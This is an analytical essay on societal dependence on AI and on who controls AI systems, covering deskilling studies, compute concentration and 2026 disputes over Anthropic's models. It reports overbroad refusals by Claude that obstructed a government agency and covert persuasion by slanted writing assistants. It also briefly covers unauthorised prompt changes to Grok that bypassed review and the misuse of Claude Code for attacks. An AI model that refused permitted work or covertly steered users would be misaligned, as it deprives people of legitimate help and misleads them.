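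Oh and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students, to give up language models for four working days. They worked more slowly, sent emails in imperfect English and put some jobs off until the study was over. They also went back to search engines and asked other people, whom some found more helpful than the AI. One student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a programming assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and so had no older method to return to. The study can't show how common her situation is, because it had only ten participants, all selected for their reliance on AI.

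Both studies removed AI from a few people while everyone around them kept it, so the effect on a whole society could be smaller or larger. It could be smaller because individuals need AI partly to keep up with others who use it. A participant in the Korean study said that anyone who doesn't use AI is "the only one losing out", and that disadvantage would vanish if competitors lost AI too. The effect could be larger because a single firm without AI can hire a contractor who still has it, an option a whole society would not have.

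### Do people lose the older skills?

In the bargaining example, the supplier's payment rose from 30 to 50 when the society's fallback fell to nothing. Studies of skill offer evidence on whether that fallback has started to shrink.

The most widely discussed study of whether doctors lose skill after working with AI appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. It followed 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, whose clinics had begun using AI that highlights suspicious growths. The study compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some before the clinics introduced it and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. But a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload between the two periods could also have lowered the rate. Sánchez (2026),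 in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the result as a signal that needs testing.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

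| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers accounted for differences between patients and doctors, neither group's results without AI had changed significantly. A fall like the one in the Lancet study would multiply the odds of finding a growth by about 0.73. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors was 0.93, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12, so a fall that large looks unlikely among them.

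However, the two studies counted different kinds of growth, and the Norwegian one had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the final phase. None of the doctors used the AI for much more than 300 examinations, and ten years of daily use might have a different effect.

AI may even teach people skills that they keep. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied only six doctors, but found that those who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained without it. In a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that Wu cites, customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept much of their faster pace when it went down. They had apparently learned its routines.

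How people use AI seems to matter a good deal. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, some participants solved fraction problems with a chatbot that already had the answers, and others worked alone. The researchers then took the chatbot away without warning. Over the last three problems, people who'd had the chatbot got 71% right and the others 77%. The first experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but that result is less reliable because the researchers had excluded more weak participants from the group that worked alone.

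Participants who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers got 65% right, compared with 76% among those who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use it, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. The people who worked without the chatbot had more practice before the test, and some of the others may have stopped trying. It is unlikely that anyone forgot how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. But if students practised less or gave up in this way over years of schooling, many would never learn the skill.

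### How a fallback can disappear without anyone forgetting anything

A society can also lose its fallback when staff numbers fall. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which AI support cut the work of reading breast scans by 44% and found more cancers. Suppose a screening programme with 100 scan readers adopts the system and lets its staff shrink to 56. If the AI stops, those 56 still know how to read scans, but each has about 1.8 times as much work, so the programme must screen fewer women or make them wait.

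Suppose the programme also stops teaching new doctors to read scans without AI, and 4% of those who can do it leave each year. After ten years 37 remain, and after 17 years 28. The AI is no better than before and scans arrive on time, so nobody has an obvious reason to worry. But rebuilding is now more necessary and would take longer, because the 28 doctors who could train replacements would also have to read all the scans without the AI.

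The decline in human skill isn't inevitable. A hospital that wants doctors to check the AI's readings has to keep teaching them to do the readings themselves, so it also keeps doctors who can take over if the AI is unavailable. As the AI becomes more reliable, there is less reason to check it, and managers will find it easier to cut the training budget.

There is good evidence so far of short-term dependence on AI. An outage delays work for a few days, and some people now have tasks they can't or won't do by hand. Dependence on one model appears slight, and dependence on one supplier appears moderate for customers who have time to switch. Europe's dependence on American suppliers probably goes deeper, though nobody has measured the effect of losing them. The claim that a whole society would face ruin without AI is still a forecast. Essential services such as a hospital or a tax office could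 become that dependent long before the rest of society, if they run on AI from minute to minute and have stopped training people in the older method.

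## What controlling an AI system consists of

The control premise is that a few identifiable parties can withhold or steer the AI systems a society needs. "Whoever controls the AI" may mean several parties, each able to do something the others can't, though people usually have the developer in mind, such as OpenAI or Google. A developer may rent its computers from a rival, rely on chips that only one manufacturer can make, and answer to a government that can order it to stop.

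*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and the winner of a fair lottery doesn't control the draw, because they can't win reliably. The paper also requires whoever is in control to have enough capacity to cope with "disturbances", the events that push things off course. A heater that keeps a room at 20°C on mild days but not in a blizzard doesn't give its owner control of the temperature in winter.

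A party controls an AI system to the extent that it can get the system to do what it wants, or to stop, despite disturbances such as cunning users, leaked copies and court orders. A party may therefore control whether a system runs without controlling what it writes. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. For example, a supplier may be able to disconnect a hospital in seconds, but if it has signed a contract not to and intends to honor it, it has less control in practice than its equipment would allow.

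### Chips and their makers

Nvidia, an American chip designer, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. According to the investor Judith Dada in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, other parts of the supply chain are held by the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML; South Korea, which makes high-bandwidth memory; and Japan, which owns a significant share of chip-making equipment.

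These companies can refuse to sell new chips, but customers can still run their existing models as well as before on the chips they already have. A refusal works slowly, by shrinking the customer's share of the world's AI computing capacity. Stanford HAI estimates that this capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that held 10% of the total and received no more chips would hold 3% after one year and 0.9% after two. A chip maker also has no practical way to change what a model tells its users.

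Buyers have some alternatives to Nvidia. *AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. But TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, so customers can leave Nvidia much more easily than they can leave TSMC. China's alternative is weaker. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

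Governments can overrule chip makers by restricting exports, as the United States does with sales to China. Smugglers can partly evade these restrictions. Epoch AI estimates that they brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

### Data centres and electricity

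Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to estimates that Epoch AI published in October 2026 from customs records and production data. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's earlier count of large chip clusters, as of May 2025, put the United States at about three-quarters and China at 15%. The two estimates measure different things, so the lower figure for China doesn't necessarily mean its share fell. Dada puts Europe at 5%.

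China's share is the least certain of these figures. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, warned that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China's infrastructure is opaque. The smuggling estimate suggests how large the error could be. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's total, China has about 2 million, or 12% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. The lowest and highest smuggling estimates would put its share at about 9% and 17%. The United States would be far ahead in each case.

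A data center's location determines which police force could enter it and which grid supplies its power. It doesn't determine who uses the computers inside, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes, because customers abroad can reach many of them through cloud services. Ownership is separate from both location and use. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

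Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of the leading models don't own the chips they use. Some rent from competitors. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX, which owns the rival chatbot Grok, $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity. The owner of the machines could switch them off or decline to renew the lease, and the developer would struggle to replace so much capacity quickly. Contracts and courts limit what the owner can do, and a power company or grid regulator could also stop the machines.

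However, the leading developers do not yet use most of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI thinks a lot of it goes elsewhere, though the leading developers' share may grow much larger within a few years. If they stopped serving a country, some of the capacity they don't use could run open-weight models instead, provided the owners of that capacity agreed.

### Trained weights and the training behind them

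A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers that it controls or that a trusted cloud company runs for it. Everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model has this layer of control. A thief who copied closed weights would have it too, and the developer couldn't switch off the stolen copy.

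Cloud companies that host closed models also have some control over how long the models stay available. Amazon's and Google's cloud services set their own schedules for retiring Claude models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A customer might therefore lose access to a Claude model on one service while it is still available elsewhere.

Training gives a model its habits, including what it refuses, which sources it favours and how it describes a political dispute. Only the developer of a closed model can change these habits at will, though it may let customers train an adapted version. The developer could also train the model to secretly favour one person. Someone with an open-weight model can retrain it, and so partly overrule the developer, but this takes skill and money, and habits nobody has noticed are hard to remove.

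The developer's control over behaviour is also imperfect, because training shapes a system's tendencies without dictating each answer. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and argue that we should treat some AI systems as actors in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, since these systems already screen job applicants and decide loan applications with little human involvement. Their claim is about how the systems function and doesn't credit them with personhood. But the lack of human involvement in each decision is weak evidence that nobody is in control. A bank that sets a lending rule and can change it controls the lending without reviewing any applications. It loses that control if the system departs from the rule and the bank can't detect or correct this.

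### Instructions, terms of use and the access switch

Most AI systems also follow written instructions that the user doesn't see, usually called a system prompt. The developer can change them in minutes without retraining the model. A company that builds a product on someone else's model adds its own instructions, so an airline and the developer may share control of the chatbot on the airline's website. Users sometimes get around both sets of instructions by wording a request cleverly.

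The terms of use define what customers may do with the system, but they are only as effective as their enforcement. The means of enforcement is control over the accounts and passwords people use to reach the model. Whoever runs these can exclude one person, one firm or a whole country without interrupting access for everyone else. The developer normally has this control, but a cloud company that resells the model has its own access controls too. Within the developer, the staff who manage access answer to the chief executive and the board.

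### The state with jurisdiction

A government can act on every layer within its reach. It can ban chip exports, refuse a permit for a data centre, seize equipment, or order a company to change or withdraw a model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Courts and legislatures can in principle overrule such orders, but users may have gone months without the system by then.

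The state matters to the premise because it has authority over companies that otherwise compete. The five companies with 71% of AI computing capacity are all American, so foreign customers get little protection from being able to choose among them, as with the two suppliers under one authority in the bargaining example.

The companies are also connected through investment. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, names Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as the main players in its report *Artificial Power*, and notes that Microsoft backs OpenAI while Amazon and Google back Anthropic. An investor can't necessarily direct the company it has invested in, but one that also rents computing power to the company has an additional means of pressure. Still, even AI Now describes the industry's power as "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption".

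Suppose a German hospital uses Claude through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic, Amazon and the US government could each stop the service. Only Anthropic, whoever wrote the hospital software's instructions to Claude, and a government able to compel either of them could deliberately change Claude's answers while keeping the service running. The control premise is therefore true of closed models in the sense that a small, identifiable set of parties can stop or alter them. These parties don't necessarily act together, and any one of them may be able to block another. If the hospital instead ran an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer could neither stop the model nor change its answers.

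### The power to cut off

OpenAI provided a well-documented example in 2026. On 14 August, SpaceX completed its purchase of the company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool that offers models from several developers. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, announced that OpenAI would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would give it no new models before then. OpenAI said that, given its experience with Elon Musk's companies, it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. Its contract let it cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership, and it gave the longest notice the contract provided for.

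Cursor had plenty of other options when OpenAI threatened to end its access. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could still have reached those models in Cursor with their own accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reported.

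OpenAI did not carry out the cut-off. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that lets the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, keep OpenAI's models and adds the newer GPT-6 family. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs.

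OpenAI may have won those protections by threatening to leave. But it gave wider access in return, the financial terms are secret, and neither company has explained the change. TechCrunch, as relayed by Clubic, guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX didn't want to weaken a product it had just bought for $60 billion. If so, both had something to lose, and the result resembles an ordinary commercial bargain. The case clearly shows that a supplier can decide to drop a major customer over a lack of trust, but it is poor evidence of what a supplier could extract from a customer with no other supplier.

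A supplier also cuts customers off when it retires an old model, though it demands nothing from them. TecAdmin reports that OpenAI scheduled the original GPT-5 models for removal from its API on 11 December 2026, after which software that requests them by name would fail.

### The power to refuse a use

A controller can also keep serving a customer while forbidding particular uses. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US military was about a restriction of this kind. Such restrictions can fail, as one did in the same Cursor affair. Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models, which OpenAI's terms forbade. This was a failure of control in Chin and colleagues' sense, because OpenAI had set a goal and failed to achieve it. Training a model to decline a request is harder to evade than a contract clause, but it only helps when the model can tell a forbidden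 use from a permitted one. A request to summarise a document looks the same whatever the customer does with the summary.

### The power to observe

The computers that run a model have to receive a question to answer it, so a supplier can usually read what people ask unless it has committed not to. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had detected a group using Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, and that it had closed the group's accounts. It believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic could close the accounts because it had seen how they were being used. A supplier that couldn't see how customers used its system would have trouble enforcing its terms.

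With the same access, a supplier could read a ministry's draft tax plans or a rival's designs. Contracts and privacy law restrict this, and some customers pay for services that keep no records. But in May 2025 a US judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The developer of an open-weight model does not see what users do with it on their own machines.

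### The power to steer

Google plans to retire its Gemini 2.5 models and, from December 2026 at the earliest, send requests for them to newer ones, TecAdmin reports. This is a mild and openly announced kind of steering. Customers' software would keep working, but the answers would change, and a customer who hadn't read the notice might not realise that a different model was producing them.

The clearest political examples involve Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic, and had circumvented the company's review of such changes. One person with access to the instructions had therefore changed what Grok told a very large audience about politics.

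That July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI said that instructions active for about 16 hours, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, had made the chatbot echo extremist posts by users. It is easier to change what a system says than to make it say what you want. Changing the instructions changed Grok's output, but xAI said it had not intended this result. The company had not allowed for the effect of users' posts.

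### From persuasion in an experiment to control of opinion

The Grok cases show that a controller can change what people read, but they don't show whether readers change their minds. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favor one side. People with the slanted assistant wrote posts that 500 independent judges rated as closer to its position, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had moved the same way. Many hadn't noticed the slant. The assistant influenced people without openly arguing with them, so the experiment is a good model of how a supplier might steer people through a tool they use for something else.

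Open persuasion can be stronger. In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than questionnaire answers because people are less likely to give away money just to be agreeable.

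An earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and others, 2025), indicates which layers supply this ability. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less. A developer can use both of the stronger methods. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so critics of a supplier that used them would have more errors to find.

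Experiments on AI persuasion remove most of the obstacles that someone trying to control public opinion would face. Participants agree to take part and pay attention for several minutes, while no rival argues back and no newspaper exposes the AI's slant. Outside experiments, people ignore most political messages and hear from friends, parties and other AI systems that disagree. A change in opinion measured right after a conversation may also fade by the next election.

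Suppose 51 of every 100 voters favour a tax on technology companies and 49 oppose it. Forty of the 100 ask the same AI system about politics, and its slant turns two supporters into opponents, leaving 49 in favour and 51 against. If 60 had favoured the tax, the same slant would have left 58 in favour. If a rival system had moved two voters the other way, the two effects would have cancelled out. So an AI supplier with a modest persuasive effect could decide a close vote without being able to choose what the public thinks. To control opinion in Chin and colleagues' sense, it would have to get the majority it wanted on issue after issue, including those on which most people already disagreed with it.

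It would also have to avoid getting caught. People noticed Grok's behaviour within hours because it was crude and public. A slight slant in millions of private conversations would leave no public record, and an outsider could find it only by asking the system the same questions many times and comparing its answers with those of other systems.

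## Two disputes over access to AI in 2026

Two disputes in 2026 concerned who may use Anthropic's AI and for what. In June the US government ordered the company to deny foreigners access to its newest models. Since February the company has been fighting the US military over whether a supplier can forbid particular uses of its AI. Together, the two cases bear on all four premises.

### Why a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

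Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave a smaller group of customers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed. Fable's safeguards limited its use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

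On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had given it no detailed written grounds. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

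Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans. A supplier can see which account a request comes from, but usually not the user's nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because the order applied to a French engineer living in Seattle but not to an American living in Paris. Many requests also arrive through other companies' software. If an American bank's chatbot passes customers' questions to Fable 5, Anthropic knows the bank but not the person typing. The bank would have a problem too, because letting a foreign employee in the United States use a controlled model can count as an export. Anthropic could presumably have built nationality checks eventually, but shutting the models off completely was the quickest way to be sure of obeying the order.

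The order therefore hurt American businesses as well as foreign ones. Because its own voters and taxpayers lost the service, the government had a reason to end the suspension. If AI companies now build reliable nationality checks to comply with the next order, that reason will weaken, and governments will find it easier to cut off only foreigners.

### What Fable's users lost

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, and the order didn't cover other companies' models. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every tool that could call Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and either disable it or send its requests to another model. It also warned them to check first whether customer contracts, data rules or industry regulations required a review of the replacement. Software that automatically adopted the latest model needed particular attention because it might have switched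 a business to Fable 5 without anyone there deciding to.

For most customers, though, switching meant going back to a model they had been using the week before.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but the date alone doesn't show who gave way. If Anthropic got the model back by strengthening its safeguards, the government had used a cut-off to win a concession, as the leverage premise describes. If officials decided that the risk was smaller than they had feared, they won no concession. Either way, the dispute was about a weakness in one product, and the government wasn't using the suspension to make the model's users do anything.

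The case is much better evidence about who controls the AI. Anthropic ran the models, but a government department was able to stop them three days after their release. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' flagship products with little warning. The suspension prompted calls in Europe for AI that the US government can't switch off.

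### How the Pentagon dispute began

The military dispute, by contrast, began with the company refusing the government. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024 and a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic allowed them to use it for some things that it forbids ordinary customers to do, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

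That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to operate weapons without human control, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

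The Pentagon also had a serious argument. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. A general who plans an operation around an AI system needs to know its maker won't object halfway through. Unlike Anthropic, the government is also answerable to voters for what the military does.

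On 3 January US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports, submitted to the court by Anthropic itself, that the company had raised concerns with the military contractor Palantir about its own technology's part in the raid. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested he had misunderstood, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

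### The threats of February

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin noted that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, whereas declaring it a supply chain risk meant treating it as a danger.

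Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. He followed this with a formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

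Customers who find a supplier's terms unacceptable ordinarily buy from someone else, and nobody disputed that the Pentagon could do so. The measures against Anthropic went further by threatening its sales to other customers. In terms of the bargaining example, a government, unlike a hospital or a town council, can raise what the supplier would lose if negotiations broke down, even if it is only a small customer itself.

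### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Congress has assigned cases under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how differences in the two laws' wording decided the cases.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713, from a 2018 supply chain act |
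|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

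In California, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after the military installed it. It had also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin thought the government didn't really fear sabotage, because right after the February measures it was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic and told the company "we are very close here". But she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

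Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude in the ordinary sense of the word when it trains the model to decline certain tasks. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 act doesn't require a bad motive. The Pentagon could therefore treat the possibility that Anthropic would build in unwelcome restrictions as a supply chain risk.

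The two readings of the laws are compatible, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The majority's and Lin's findings about motive are harder to reconcile. The Pentagon had done business with Anthropic throughout years of the company's public advocacy of AI safety, so the majority decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for that advocacy. Lin had concluded from much the same facts that the government wanted to make an example of a critic.

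### Power over a model that the supplier can no longer reach

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no remote "kill switch" for Claude. The majority replied that Anthropic trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

Suppose the military installs a version of Claude in March, on computers that Anthropic can't reach. That copy will behave the same way in December, whatever Anthropic wants. But by then other armies may have something better, and the military will want a newer version. Anthropic could train that version to refuse to help choose targets. So Anthropic has some power over a customer that already has a working copy, because the customer will need the next one.

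This adds to the leverage premise, but it has limits. The military can test a new version before installing it and keep the old one if the new one refuses too much. It would notice an outright refusal quickly, though it might miss a subtle bias in the advice. The same reasoning applies to every company that trains closed models. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If so, replacing Anthropic with a more agreeable supplier removes an announced refusal, but the new supplier can also retrain its model.

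It's also unclear how much of Anthropic's refusal was built into the model. Lin found that the limits in the Pentagon's contract were promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic also couldn't directly see how the military used Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority relied instead on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude".

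In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority cited such refusals even though Anthropic had resolved them. The episode shows that a supplier's general safeguards can obstruct a government body by accident, though Anthropic wasn't using them to gain anything.

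### The dissent and what it fears

Henderson argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". On her reading, the law covers deliberate subversion and deceit, but not a contractor openly stating a restriction and honestly enforcing it.

She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review adds that the government might be able to call almost any software company a supply chain risk, since most can cut off a customer that doesn't pay and most can send out updates. The ruling would then give the government leverage over its suppliers, justified by the leverage they might have over it.

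The ruling considerably worsens what the government could do to a supplier that resists its demands, and suppliers will consider that when deciding whether to resist. This remains true even if, as the Pentagon could argue, it excluded Anthropic only after months of negotiation over terms it considered essential. In March, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called the designation political theatre that would "not stick". (Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.) So far their prediction has been right for one of the two designations.

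On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

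The exclusion covers work for the Pentagon but not for the rest of the federal government. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

### How hard it was to replace Claude

The military still needed Claude for a while after Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic and wrote "We don't need it, we don't want it". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. Under Hegseth's designation, Anthropic was also to keep supplying the military for a six-month transition period. Anthropic pointed out to the court that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep providing Claude while forbidding contractors to use it.

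The 180 days allowed for removing Claude would have ended on 2 September, but Mondaq gives the Pentagon's deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activity as 30 September. The work may have taken longer than planned, or the lawsuits may have slowed it. On 20 November Michael said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain, which does not rule out other uses.

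For contractors, the difficulty has been finding out which of their software uses Claude. A company's accounting or personnel software may include it, and National Law Review says it is unclear whether the ban covers such tools when they support a military contract only indirectly. Some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. Customers who don't know they use an AI system can't plan to replace it, so a sudden cut-off harms them more.

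Hegseth said that he had many other vendors, and the Pentagon evidently preferred switching to accepting two restrictions, which suggests that losing Claude was a moderate setback. This doesn't show how well the replacements work, since an official who has ordered a change has little reason to admit that the new system is worse. The substitutes also limited Anthropic's power, because although it could decide what its own product would do, it couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying autonomous weapons or surveillance tools from someone else.

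Anthropic had alternatives as well. It told the courts that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its $200 million agreement with the Pentagon was worth a quarter of 1% of that. The Pentagon's most powerful threat was therefore to Anthropic's other business, and Lin's injunction blocked much of that threat.

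The day after the share sale, Michael repeated that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and said that its terms forbid weapons development. His claim about the terms conflicts with RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), which reports that Anthropic had permitted weapons development, and with Lin's finding that the company had insisted on only two restrictions.

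### Who had power over whom

Anthropic could refuse, but it showed little sign of having leverage over its customer and even offered to help it leave. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the contract, as Emerson's theory would predict when the customer has other suppliers.

The state was much stronger, though it didn't get everything it wanted either. One order stopped Fable 5 worldwide. In the other dispute, Hegseth made severe threats and carried out several, but Anthropic still wouldn't accept his terms. The company told the court that giving up the two limits would contradict its founding purpose. It may also have expected judges to block the harshest measures.

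The courts did restrain the government, with some delay. Lin issued a first ruling in Anthropic's favour on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). That was 17 days after the company sued, which is fast for a court. But the whole Fable suspension lasted only slightly longer, so a cut-off can end before judges have time to rule on it.

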